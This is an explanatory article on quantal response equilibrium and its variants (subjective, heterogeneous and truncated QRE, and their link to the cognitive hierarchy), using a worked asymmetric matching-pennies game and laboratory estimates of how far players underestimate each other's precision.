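# Subjective quantal response and noisy introspection: models of games in which players misjudge each other's errors

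## What does quantal response equilibrium assume players know about each other's errors?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. It describes players who make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more by them. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the model, and experimenters have since used it to account for laboratory behaviour that doesn't fit the older theory of perfectly rational players. QRE makes the strong assumption that every player knows how error-prone the others are. Two later models relax this assumption. Subjective quantal response equilibrium allows players to have mistaken beliefs about how precisely others choose, and noisy introspection allows each further step of reasoning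 about the other person to be noisier than the last.

### An example game

Two players, Row and Column, each make one choice without seeing the other's. They play only once, which makes this a one-shot game. Row picks U or D, Column picks L or R, and the table shows their payoffs, with Row's first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants the outcome to be in cell (U, L) or (D, R), and Column wants it to be in one of the other two cells. The game is matching pennies with one prize made four times as large. The economist Jack Ochs ran it in a 1995 experiment.

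Row chooses U with probability p, and Column chooses L with probability q. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Row's expected payoff is 4q from U and 1 − q from D. Column's expected payoff is 1 − p from L and p from R.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. No pair of definite choices qualifies here, because in every cell one player would gain by switching. So both must randomise, and a rational player randomises only between actions with equal expected payoffs. Row's two actions have equal expected payoffs when 4q = 1 − q, so q = 0.2. Column's do when 1 − p = p, so p = 0.5.

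In this Nash equilibrium, Row's probability of choosing U depends only on Column's payoffs. If Row's big prize for U were 1 instead of 4, Row would still choose U half the time, and only Column would behave differently, choosing L with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. Most people would expect quadrupling the prize to change how often Row chooses U, and they would be right.

### The logit response

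QRE replaces the exact best response with a smoother rule. In its most common version, the logit response, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ times its expected payoff). With two actions only the difference in expected payoffs matters:

Pr(action 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 2)))

λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1. At λ = 1 a player picks the better of two actions about 52 percent of the time when it is better by 0.1, 73 percent when it is better by 1, and 95 percent when it is better by 3. Because λ multiplies payoffs, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the payoffs.

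*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), an introduction to the subject, attributes the randomness in players' choices either to bounded rationality (people slip or misjudge) or to influences on the player that an observer can't see. Under the second explanation, a random private disturbance shifts the appeal of each action, and the player chooses the best action given those disturbances. If the disturbances follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-shaped, they produce the logit formula. Both explanations give the same choice probabilities, but being wrong about the noise would mean something different under each.

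For the example game with λ = 1 for both players, the response equations are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2p))).

A QRE is a pair (p, q) that satisfies both conditions at once, so each player responds noisily to the other's actual choice probabilities. One way to find it is to compute each player's response to the other in turn until the probabilities settle. Suppose Column starts at q = 0.5. Then U is worth 2 to Row and D only 0.5, so Row chooses U with probability 0.818. In response, Column lowers the probability of L to 0.346. Row then lowers the probability of U to 0.675, Column raises L to 0.413, Row raises U to 0.744, and Column lowers L to 0.380. The changes roughly halve each round, and the probabilities converge to p = 0.722 and q = 0.391.

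So Row chooses U 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the Nash equilibrium. This is the own-payoff effect that the Nash solution lacks. If Row chose U exactly half the time, Column's two actions would be worth the same, and a logit player chooses equally good actions with equal probability. But when Column chooses each action half the time, U is worth four times as much to Row as D, so Row would choose U more than half the time. In the Nash equilibrium, an indifferent Column can still choose L with probability 0.2, which makes Row indifferent too and therefore willing to choose U half the time.

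The solution moves as precision changes:

| λ (both players) | Row chooses U | Column chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.205 |
| no limit | 0.500 | 0.200 |

Row's probability rises, then falls back to the Nash value. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, in general, logit QRE approaches Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero. The loop, however, does not always find the solution. At λ = 2 it never settles, and Row's probability ends up jumping back and forth between about 0.32 and 0.99, while the solution is 0.719. In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) warns practitioners against such loops, and his software instead follows the solution as λ changes.

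In Ochs's experiment, sixteen people played the game for more than fifty rounds, in fixed roles and with a randomly drawn partner each time. Turocy reports that row players chose U 53 percent of the time in the first sixteen rounds, then 57 and 61 percent in the next two blocks of rounds. That is the direction QRE predicts, but the best-fitting QRE had U at about 61 or 62 percent in all three blocks, which was too high at the start. In the last four rounds U fell to 46 percent and Nash equilibrium fit best, though four rounds are little evidence. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found the same overshoot across Ochs's games and attributed it to risk aversion, which makes a large prize count for less than its face value. Their explanation changes players' preferences but still assumes their beliefs are correct.

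### Correct, shared and undiminished

*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2019) describes QRE as allowing noise in actions while keeping the assumption that beliefs are correct. This assumption covers several different beliefs, and the loop helps separate them because each of its stages corresponds to a belief that Row might hold.

Most obviously, players must have correct beliefs about each other's precision. Row's 0.722 is a response to Column choosing L 39 percent of the time, and a Row player who calculates that 39 percent from the payoff table must use the true λ in Column's equation. A Row player who believed Column chose each action with equal probability (λ = 0) would stop at the first stage of the loop and choose U with probability 0.818.

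But Row can know Column's precision and still misjudge how Column will play. Suppose that both players have λ = 1 and Row knows it, but Row thinks Column expects Row to flip a coin (p = 0.5). Column would then be indifferent and flip a coin too, so Row again chooses U with probability 0.818. Row's mistake is now about Column's belief, and it distorts Row's choice just as much. If the mistake is one level higher, so that Row thinks Column thinks Row expects Column to flip a coin, Row chooses U with probability 0.675, the loop's next value.

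This is why QRE, read as a theory of how players reason, requires common knowledge of the precisions and not just accuracy, meaning that everyone knows the precisions, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (2016), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, note that the literature already characterises Nash equilibrium in terms of common knowledge of rationality. In QRE the noise has to be commonly known as well. Letting people differ in precision doesn't remove the requirement. In the heterogeneous QRE that Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) define in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, each player's own λ is private, but the distribution from which nature draws it is still common knowledge.

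The easiest requirement to miss is that players know the noise equally well at every level of reasoning. When Row predicts Column, Row uses λ = 1. Row also uses λ = 1 when predicting Column's prediction of Row, and at every later level, including the hundredth. This is somewhat unrealistic, since it is hard even to work out what a friend thinks you think about their plans. The assumption is separate from the other two because a player could know every λ and still lose track of the reasoning at the third level.

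Whether noise should grow with each layer of belief depends on what the noise represents. Liu and Maccheroni (2021), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, point out that if the noise consists of private disturbances with a commonly known distribution, that distribution is a fact about the population and has no reason to differ between layers. Growing noise makes sense only as a limit on reasoning, because players are more likely to make mistakes at deeper steps. A model with growing noise therefore assumes bounded rationality, and can't be defended on the grounds that every player is optimising given their private disturbances.

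Liu and Maccheroni also asked whether common knowledge of the noise, together with common belief in rationality, is enough to produce QRE. They eliminate the choice probabilities that these assumptions rule out. Some Row players have private disturbances that favour U so strongly that they will choose it whatever they expect of Column, which sets a lower bound on the probability of U. Others favour D just as strongly, which sets an upper bound. Column can work out these bounds, which narrows what Column might do, which narrows what Row might do, and so on. Every QRE survives this process. In some games nothing else does, so the assumptions are enough to produce QRE. In other games much else survives. Their counterexample is the matching pennies game with a prize of 9 and λ = 5, where the lower bounds stay extremely close to zero and the assumptions rule out almost nothing.

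In the example game, whether elimination leads to a single prediction depends on λ. At λ = 1, the first round confines Row's probability of U to between 0.27 and 0.98, the second to between 0.59 and 0.93, and later rounds converge on 0.722. At λ = 2, the bounds stop tightening at about 0.32 and 0.99. The loop jumped between these same two values because it uses the same response equations as elimination. At λ = 1, the effect of a mistaken belief high in the chain fades on the way down to an action. At λ = 2 it doesn't, so each player also needs a correct expectation of what the other will do, which they can't get from knowing everybody's precision.

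### Why it matters that the game is played once

If people play the same game repeatedly with changing partners, most of this worry goes away, because experience can stand in for the knowledge that QRE assumes. Row doesn't need to know Column's λ or beliefs, since Row can watch how often Column players choose L and respond to that frequency. Goeree and colleagues describe QRE in this spirit in their 2018 introduction, as a state with nothing left to learn, because beliefs already match the choices that follow from them.

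A one-shot game gives Row no experience to learn from, so Row has to work out Column's 0.391 by reasoning from a guess at λ. A simulation by Turocy gives some idea of how accurate that guess could be. He generated 100 data sets of 50 plays each from players with a true λ of 1.5 (payoffs in cents, so the figure isn't comparable with the λ = 1 above) and estimated λ from each. The estimates ran from 0 to above 5, and the middle half lay between about 1.05 and 1.88. Even an observer with the right model and 50 observations can still be off by a wide margin, and Row has no observations.

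Row might base a guess about precision on other games. Goeree and colleagues caution that there is no prior reason to expect a precision that fits one experiment to fit another with different people and different payment rules. Their introduction also includes a case where an earlier estimate worked rather well. In a laboratory market where the higher-priced seller still sold almost as much as the lower-priced one, logit QRE with a λ estimated from an earlier experiment predicted an average price of 128, and the observed average was 121. So precision can carry over from one game to another. But a player is in a far worse position than a researcher with such an estimate, because the player must guess the precision and also trust that the opponent has guessed the same.

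Rogers and colleagues suggest that models in which players mispredict what others do could be useful for one-shot games, and for complex games in which players haven't yet learned to predict each other accurately. Goeree and Holt go further in *A Model of Noisy Introspection*. They build a model specifically for one-shot games and don't require beliefs to match decisions.

### Wrong beliefs with exact choices

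Level-k models, an older and better-known way to drop correct beliefs, include almost no noise. A level-0 player chooses at random, and each higher-level player gives the exact best response to the level just below, believing that everyone else is at that level. In the example game, a level-1 Row expects a coin-flip and chooses U. A level-2 Column expects U and chooses R, and a level-3 Row expects R and chooses D. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, a level-3 player instead expects a mixture of level-0, level-1 and level-2 opponents, in their true relative proportions. A level-3 Row may then choose U instead of D. If level-0 and level-1 Columns both flip coins (a level-1 Column is indifferent here), this Row still expects a fair amount of L, and U remains the better action unless level-2 players make up more than 60 percent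 of the Columns that Row imagines.

Rogers and colleagues contrast QRE, in which players have accurate beliefs but don't always choose best responses, with cognitive hierarchy, in which players best respond to inaccurate beliefs. Real players may well choose noisily and also misjudge their opponents. Rogers and colleagues credit Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, in 1995, with the first model of experimental data to combine noisy responses with players' belief that others reason less deeply than they do.

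## How can a model let players be wrong about each other's precision?

In QRE, the same λ determines how precisely a player chooses and how precisely everyone else expects that player to choose. A model in which those expectations can be wrong needs a second quantity, the attributed precision, which is the precision that one player believes another to have. The early models treat attributed precision as a single number, and the more general ones treat it as a distribution.

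### A single guess about the opponent

In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested logit QRE's prediction that paying people more for the same game should change how they play it, because λ multiplies payoffs. Their data gave little support to this, and they extended the model so that λ could differ between people. Rogers and colleagues describe their version with subjective beliefs as one in which each player has their own λ and believes that everyone else has the same λ as they do. They call these beliefs self-centred.

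Self-centred play is easy to work out. A self-centred player with λ = 1 thinks that the opponent also has λ = 1 and that the opponent thinks the same about them. QRE describes this situation, so the player makes the QRE choice for λ = 1 whatever the opponent's true precision. In a population of self-centred players, each person therefore plays their part in the QRE for their own λ.

Suppose that in the example game half the players in each role have λ = 0.5 and the other half have λ = 5. The previous section's table gives the QRE values for these precisions. The imprecise Rows choose U 66 percent of the time and the precise ones 63 percent. The imprecise Columns choose L 46 percent of the time and the precise ones 22 percent, for an average of 34 percent. The imprecise Rows expect 46 percent and the precise ones expect 22, so every Row is wrong. When Column chooses L 34 percent of the time,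 U is worth about twice as much to Row as D. A Row with λ = 5 who knew this would choose U 97 percent of the time instead of 63.

*Ignoring the rationality of others* (Weizsäcker, 2003) uses one parameter for a player's own precision and another for the precision the player attributes to the opponent. Beliefs are self-centred when the two are equal. The two can also differ, so a player can be precise and think others careless, or the reverse.

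The next table applies this to Row when both players have λ = 1. Row's own λ and the precision Row attributes to Column don't determine what Row thinks Column believes, so the calculation also assumes that Row thinks Column knows Row's λ and what Row expects. Row therefore solves the two QRE equations with λ = 1 in Row's equation and the attributed precision in Column's.

| Precision Row attributes to Column | Probability of L that Row expects | Row chooses U |
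|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
| 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.764 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.391 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.596 |
| no limit | 0.200 | 0.500 |

Underestimating Column's precision strengthens the own-payoff effect, because Row doesn't expect Column to avoid L to keep Row from winning the big prize. Overestimating it weakens the effect. In the last line of the table, Row expects a perfectly precise Column to choose L 20 percent of the time. This makes Row's two actions equally good, so Row chooses each half the time, which is the Nash probability, even though this Row is no more precise than the others in the table. A Row with λ = 0 would also choose U half the time, so the average choice alone can't show whether Row is choosing at random or greatly overestimating Column's precision.

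### A distribution of beliefs

Someone playing a stranger would more plausibly assign some probability to the stranger being careful and some to the stranger being careless than settle on a single guess. Rogers and colleagues build this uncertainty into subjective quantal response equilibrium (SQRE), in which a player's λ is called their type. Each player knows their own type and has a probability distribution over the types of the others. This distribution may be wrong, and it may depend on the player's own type, so careful and careless players can hold different views of the population.

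In the example game, let p(λ) be the probability that a Row of type λ chooses U, and let q(λ) be the probability that a Column of type λ chooses L. Let f(λ′ | λ) be the probability density that a Row of type λ assigns to Column having type λ′. Three equations describe Row.

The first gives Row's belief about how Column will play, by averaging over the types that Column might be:

q̂(λ) = ∫ q(λ′) f(λ′ | λ) dλ′

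The second gives the expected payoffs that follow from this belief, which are 4q̂(λ) from U and 1 − q̂(λ) from D. The third is the logit response to those payoffs:

p(λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (5q̂(λ) − 1)))

Column has three matching equations. With more actions or more players, the same steps use the general logit formula and average the payoffs over every combination of the others' actions. An SQRE solves all the equations at once, for every type from 0 upwards. In this game a QRE is a pair of numbers, whereas an SQRE is a pair of curves giving the choices of every possible type, including those that nobody in the population has.

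Players in an SQRE know both curves and can be wrong only about where on the curve their opponents are. According to Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, SQRE differs from QRE in that the equilibrium condition applies to strategies, the rules that turn a type into choice probabilities, rather than to the choices themselves.

Suppose again that Row has λ = 1 and is certain that Column has λ = 0. Row then chooses U with probability 0.818, as in the first line of the table. Suppose Column also has λ = 1 but is right about Row's type. Column knows the curve p(λ), and therefore knows that Row chooses U 82 percent of the time, so Column chooses L with probability 0.346, compared with 0.391 in the QRE. Row also knows that a Column with λ = 1 would choose L 35 percent of the time, but is certain that this Column has λ = 0.

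Row's mistake can raise or lower Row's payoff, depending on whether Column anticipates it. In QRE, Row earns 1.30 on average. If Row underestimated Column while Column stayed at the QRE value of 0.391, Row would earn 1.39, because U is the better action and the mistaken belief makes a noisy player choose it more often. In the SQRE just described, Column anticipates the mistake and Row earns only 1.25.

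Rogers and colleagues compare SQRE to a Bayesian equilibrium, the standard solution for games in which players have private information. Most applications of Bayesian equilibrium assume a common prior, a single distribution from which everyone's beliefs derive, but SQRE does not. They also note that they could have derived the theory from the private disturbances behind the logit formula. A type with a low λ would then be a player whose disturbances vary a lot. On that reading, a Row who underestimates Column's precision believes that Column's choices depend more on private influences than they do, and need not think that Column is bad at the game.

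Goeree and Louis raise an objection to QRE that applies more strongly to SQRE. They find it inconsistent to assume that players make errors but can solve the equilibrium equations, which even a fully rational player could solve only approximately, by numerical methods. SQRE lets players hold a wider range of beliefs about each other's types, but it requires them to know whole curves that come from a harder set of equations. Goeree and Louis also consider it ad hoc to model wrong beliefs as mistakes about others' precisions. Their own model, M equilibrium, requires only that a player's beliefs rank the player's own actions in the same order as the opponent's true choice probabilities would. In the example game, U is better for Row whenever Column chooses L more than 20 percent of the time, so the beliefs 0.5 and 0.391 are equally acceptable. M equilibrium makes a vaguer prediction, however.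 It requires only that Row choose U more often than D, so it can't distinguish a Row who chooses U with probability 0.818 from one who does so with probability 0.722.

### Correct beliefs about varied opponents

SQRE by itself also rules out very little, since a researcher can choose almost any beliefs for the players. Rogers and colleagues say that the framework becomes precise only with further restrictions. The strictest is to make the true distribution of types common knowledge, which gives the heterogeneous QRE (HQRE) of the previous section, where players differ in precision but have correct beliefs about the population.

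In an HQRE, all Rows have the same expectation about Column, whatever their own type. With the earlier population, half at λ = 0.5 and half at λ = 5, they all correctly expect Column to choose L 28 percent of the time. The imprecise Rows then choose U 55 percent of the time and the precise ones 87 percent, for an average of 71 percent. With self-centred beliefs, the two types behaved almost alike, choosing U 66 and 63 percent of the time. With correct beliefs, the precise Rows take advantage of the imprecise Columns. Rogers and colleagues see this as a benefit of letting precision vary, because it gives game theory a notion of skill that it lacks when all players are equally precise.

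However, the HQRE averages, 0.711 for U and 0.278 for L, are almost the same as the 0.708 and 0.277 that ordinary QRE predicts with λ = 2.3 for everyone. Someone who saw only how often each action occurred in this game would have almost no chance of noticing that there were two kinds of player. If all players have the same λ, HQRE is exactly QRE.

Rogers and colleagues prove that an HQRE exists in every finite game. The proof starts from any guess at the average choice probabilities in each role. Each type's logit response to the guess is a single set of probabilities that changes smoothly as the guess changes. Averaging these responses over the types gives a new set of averages, which defines a continuous map from the possible averages to themselves. By a standard fixed-point theorem, at least one set of averages maps to itself, and such a set is an equilibrium. The proof can use a single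 average for each role because that is all anyone needs to form a belief, which is no longer true once different types believe different things.

### Players who can't imagine anyone better

Truncated QRE (TQRE) restricts players' beliefs to one kind of error. Each player knows the true proportions of types up to some limit and ignores all types above it. Rogers and colleagues write the limit as θ(λ) and describe it as a bound on the player's imagination. The limit rises with λ, so more precise players can imagine more precise opponents. It also can't exceed some fixed multiple of λ, so a player with λ = 0 can imagine only other players with λ = 0.

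The player scales up the probabilities of the types they don't ignore so that these total 1. If F(λ′) is the true share of players with precision λ′ or lower, a player of type λ believes that this share is F(λ′) / F(θ(λ)) for any λ′ up to the limit θ(λ), and 1 beyond it.

For example, suppose the types are 0, 1 and 2, with shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in each role, and each player considers only the types below their own. A type 2 player ignores the 30 percent of opponents who are also type 2 and rescales the other shares to sum to 1. This player therefore believes that 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 of opponents are type 0 and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 are type 1. A type 1 player believes that all opponents are type 0.

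If each type's λ equals its number, these beliefs lead to the following behaviour in the example game:

| Type | Share | L, as Row expects it | Row chooses U | U, as Column expects it | Column chooses L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | (no effect) | 0.500 | (no effect) | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.727 | 0.288 |
| Average | | | 0.795 | | 0.436 |

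The calculation goes from the top of the table to the bottom and doesn't need a fixed point. Type 0 chooses at random, type 1 responds to type 0, and type 2 responds to the mixture of the two. This partly answers the objection that error-prone players couldn't solve the equations, because these players need only a few steps of arithmetic. Rogers and colleagues point out that a fixed point is needed again if players can also imagine opponents of their own type, since each type 2 player's choice then depends on the choices of other type 2 players, and theirs depend on that player's.

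With the same population and correct beliefs, HQRE predicts U 72 percent of the time and L 39 percent. Truncation raises these to 79 and 44. Only the type 2 Columns, who are 30 percent of the Columns, see a reason to avoid L. They avoid it less than they should because they expect U 73 percent of the time, when it occurs 79 percent. The type 1 and type 2 Rows both expect L half the time, and the type 2 Rows choose U more often only because they are more precise.

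Rogers and colleagues give several reasons for truncating beliefs in this way. If players with a low λ could imagine more precise players and work out what those players would do, they would generally want to do the same, and would then no longer behave like players with a low λ. Psychologists have also found that people are often overconfident about their relative skill. Finally, working out the behaviour of more types takes effort, and the benefit of considering more precise ones probably shrinks as λ rises, so ignoring them may be sensible.

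The first of these reasons works only if the noise comes from bounded rationality. If it comes from private disturbances, imprecise players are already doing what is best for themselves and have no reason to copy anybody. Overconfidence doesn't quite lead to truncation either, because people can think they are better than most and still accept that some others are better than they are. A limit at or below one's own λ excludes this. TQRE does allow a limit above the player's own λ, but the copying argument doesn't support such a limit.

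Truncation removes the top of a distribution, which can only lower its average, so players in TQRE may underestimate the others' average precision but never overestimate it. More precise players also have more accurate beliefs, because a higher λ brings a higher limit. TQRE therefore can't describe someone who chooses very precisely but has a poor idea of how precise the others are. Weizsäcker's two-parameter model allows for both overestimation and this kind of player, as does SQRE in general.

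Every finite game has an equilibrium in this model too. Because each type has its own belief, Rogers and colleagues look for a fixed point in the joint distribution of types and actions, adapting a 1985 proof by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber for games with private information.

### How truncated beliefs lead to the cognitive hierarchy

The example with types 0, 1 and 2 resembles the cognitive hierarchy model, except that players in a cognitive hierarchy choose exact best responses. Rogers and colleagues show that TQRE reduces to the cognitive hierarchy model when the noise disappears from every type except the lowest.

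The types are evenly spaced at intervals of γ, so a level-k player has λ = kγ. The limit is θ(λ) = λ × k/(k + 1), which always falls between a player's own level and the next one down. For level 2, with λ = 2γ, the limit is 1.33γ, so the player is aware of levels 0 and 1 but not level 2. The table above uses γ = 1.

As γ grows with the shares of the levels held fixed, level 0 keeps λ = 0 and chooses at random. Every other level's λ grows without limit, so its choices approach best responses to its beliefs. In the example, the predicted averages for U and L go from 0.795 and 0.436 at γ = 1 to 0.876 and 0.371 at γ = 2. By γ = 5 they are 0.900 and 0.350, which match the predictions of a cognitive hierarchy with the same shares to three decimals. The standard cognitive hierarchy model also assumes that the shares follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of level k is τ^k × e^(−τ) / k!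 and τ is the average number of steps of reasoning.

By the theorem, for any τ and almost all finite games, a large enough γ makes the total squared difference between the two models' predicted choice probabilities as small as one likes. The proof sets aside the very high levels, which are too rare to affect the totals much, and works up through the rest. In both models, level 1 believes that everyone chooses at random, so a large enough γ brings its choices as close as needed to the best response. Once level 1 is close enough, level 2 has the same best action in both models, so a large enough γ also brings level 2's choices close to that action. The same argument applies to each level up to the highest one not set aside.

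"Almost all" excludes games in which a player at some level is indifferent between their best actions, because a small remaining error at a lower level could then determine which one they choose. The example game is one of these, since a level-1 Column is indifferent between L and R. The result still holds for it because an indifferent player divides their choices equally in both models.

Rogers and colleagues note that, at any finite γ, the model can be seen as either a downward-looking SQRE or a cognitive hierarchy with noisy choices. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) defines a quantal cognitive hierarchy that adds noise differently. In it, all players share one λ and differ only in how many steps they reason. With λ = 1, a level-2 Row in the example would choose U with probability 0.818, the same as level 1. In TQRE, a level-2 Row holds the same belief but chooses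 U with probability 0.953. TQRE thus adds the assumption, which may well be true, that people who reason further also choose more precisely.

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) describes a quantal level-k model that is closer to Weizsäcker's. Level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors, but they may be wrong about how many. A low attributed precision could mean that they think level-1 players are careless or that they think some of their opponents are at level 0. In the example, the type 2 Column who believed that 29 percent of Rows were type 0 and 71 percent were type 1 expected U 73 percent of the time. A Column who thought that every Row was at level 1 with a λ of about 0.65 would expect the same and play the same way.

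Rogers and colleagues arrange these models as a family tree with SQRE at the root. Requiring all mistaken beliefs to be truncated gives TQRE, which has two branches. On one branch, raising the limit on imagination until players can imagine everyone gives HQRE, and then giving everyone the same λ gives QRE. On the other, making the types evenly spaced levels and letting γ grow without limit gives cognitive hierarchy. In a further special case, players can imagine their own type but nobody above it. As γ grows, this becomes a mixture of random players and players who best-respond to a population that includes people like themselves. In games with a strict Nash equilibrium, where each player would lose by changing alone, the best-responding players play that equilibrium as long as random players are rare enough.

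Self-centred beliefs and Weizsäcker's model derive directly from SQRE, because a player who is certain of a single λ does not hold the true distribution with its top cut off as a belief. The same is true of level-k players, who believe that everyone else is exactly one level below them.

### When moves reveal precision

In all of these models, players choose simultaneously. If they take turns, a player can observe how precise the opponent seems to be before making the next choice. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, had already adapted QRE to sequential games. In their agent QRE, a separate agent makes a noisy choice at each decision point, even when the same player moves again. If everyone already knows the single λ that all the agents share, an opponent's blunder contains no information about precision, and the opponent's next choice is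 no more likely to be wrong.

That changes when players are unsure of each other's λ. Suppose Row thinks Column is equally likely to have λ = 0 or λ = 2, and watches Column choose between two prizes, one larger by 1. A Column with λ = 0 takes the smaller prize half the time, and a Column with λ = 2 takes it 12 percent of the time. If Column takes the smaller prize, Row's probability that λ = 0 rises from 50 to 81 percent by Bayes' rule. If Column takes the larger one, it falls only to 36 percent. A mistake is stronger evidence than a good choice here, since random players also choose well half the time.

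*Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Rampal and Stragliotto, 2023) extends agent QRE to players who differ in precision and are uncertain about each other's precision. In the first of its two models, HAQRE, players have beliefs about their opponents' precision but don't revise them during the game, so the Row in the example would stay at 50 percent after seeing the blunder. This keeps the model easy to solve when players can see all earlier moves, because one can work out what each type would do at the last move, average over the types, and work backwards to the first move.

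In the second model, players do revise their beliefs, in a way that Rampal and Stragliotto call naive and describe as a departure from equilibrium. A full equilibrium treatment of learning would be much more demanding, because Row would have to consider that a skilled Column might take the smaller prize on purpose, to look careless and profit from it later. Column would then have to consider whether Row suspected this.

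A bad move can also have causes other than low precision. Rogers and colleagues observe that there is no obvious way to extend a hierarchy of types to sequential games. Lower types might respond to simpler opponents, as before, or they might look fewer moves ahead. An opponent who looks only one move ahead can choose very precisely and still fall into a trap two moves later. Generosity is another possible cause. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. A player who passes may be making a mistake or may want the other to have more. This may be why Stragliotto, Rampal and Luis Menegetti find, in the revised version of the paper from 2025, that varied skill, subjective starting beliefs and revision of those beliefs each help fit experimental data mainly in games designed to leave little room for such motives.

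## Do people in laboratory games underestimate each other's precision?

By having people play many different games, an experimenter can estimate both a player's own precision and the precision they attribute to others, without asking what they believe. The first is estimated from how strongly the player's choices follow their expected payoffs, and the second from how much those choices depend on the other player's payoffs. In the example game, a Row who thinks Column flips a coin would choose the same way if all of Column's payoffs changed, while a Row who thinks Column is precise would react.

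In *Ignoring the rationality of others*, Weizsäcker fitted two models to three experimental data sets. Both models have separate parameters for a player's own precision and the precision that player attributes to opponents. He allowed for differences between people by estimating how each parameter is distributed among the participants. On average, people chose as if they significantly underestimated their opponents' rationality. They may not have held this belief, because someone who never thinks about the opponent makes the same choices as someone who has concluded that the opponent chooses at random.

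### Seventeen games, played once each

Rogers and colleagues ran their own experiment to compare correct beliefs with mistaken ones. In April 2004, 74 students at Caltech and UCLA played 17 matrix games once each, with a new random partner every time. The data for three games in one session were lost, which left 1,210 choices. Twelve of the games came from Stahl and Wilson's experiments, with payoffs rescaled so that round numbers such as 0 and 100 wouldn't attract choices by themselves.

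They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood. This is the sum, over all choices, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the person chose. A lower score means that the model gave higher probabilities to people's actual choices. Guessing at random among three actions adds 1.10 to the score for each choice. The table shows the scores when each model had to use the same parameter values in all 17 games. The last column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual choices.

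| Model | Beliefs about others | Parameters | Negative log-likelihood | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 0 | 1329 | 33.3% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | lower levels only | 1 | 1239 | 35.9% |
| QRE | correct | 1 | 1192 | 37.3% |
| HQRE | correct | 2 | 1183 | 37.6% |
| TQRE | lower levels only | 2 | 1164 | 38.2% |
| Observed frequencies | (best possible fit) | | 1055 | 41.8% |

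The most useful comparison is between HQRE and TQRE, because both have two parameters and let precision vary between people, but only HQRE gives players correct beliefs. TQRE's log-likelihood is 18.5 points higher, which makes the data as a whole about 100 million times more likely. Over 1,210 choices, this raises the average probability of an observed choice by only 0.6 percentage points. Some of the advantage may come from the different distributions of precision in the two models (uniform in HQRE, Poisson in TQRE) rather than from beliefs.

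In the best-fitting TQRE, the levels are 0.11 apart in λ, with payoffs in cents, and the average level is 1.57, so the average precision is 0.17. About a fifth of the players choose at random, and another third respond to payoffs but believe that everyone else chooses at random. The players above level 0 attribute an average precision of about 0.06 to others, roughly a third of the true average. TQRE doesn't allow players to overestimate each other's precision, so the experiment doesn't test whether they do.

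When each model may use new parameter values in every game, TQRE still comes first with 1093, but cognitive hierarchy moves from last place to second with 1103, ahead of HQRE (1132) and QRE (1134). This fit requires the average number of reasoning steps in cognitive hierarchy to range from 0 in some games to 13.9 in another, which is hard to reconcile with people reasoning the same way in each game. The λ in QRE also varies, from 0.03 to 0.98, and is infinite in two further games. QRE and cognitive hierarchy are within five points of each other in 12 of the 17 games, although Rogers and colleagues had expected them to be much further apart.

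### Two games with opposite results

QRE does much better than cognitive hierarchy in a game adapted from Stahl and Wilson, the eighth in their set. The game is the same for both players, so the table gives only the chooser's payoffs.

| Choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C | People | QRE | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 | 17% | 11% | 33% |
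| B | 91 | 27 | 51 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 | 63% | 64% | 33% |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose C, since a player whose opponent chooses C gets 53 from C and at most 51 from anything else. Step-by-step reasoning alternates between B and A, because B is the best reply to a random opponent, A is the best reply to B, and B is the best reply to A. Someone who expects a mixture of such players would choose C only if the mixture fell within a narrow range. Cognitive hierarchy therefore can't explain why most people chose C, and its best fit has everyone choosing at random. Truncated beliefs don't improve the fit either, since TQRE scores 78 in this game and QRE scores 73 (lower is better).

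This is weaker support for correct beliefs than it looks. QRE matches the data with a λ of about 1, ten times the value that fits the 17 games together. With λ = 0.10, it would predict that players choose C only 34 percent of the time. C is also the cautious choice, because it never pays less than 43, whereas A can pay 11 and B can pay 27. A player could choose C for that reason without predicting what the opponent will do.

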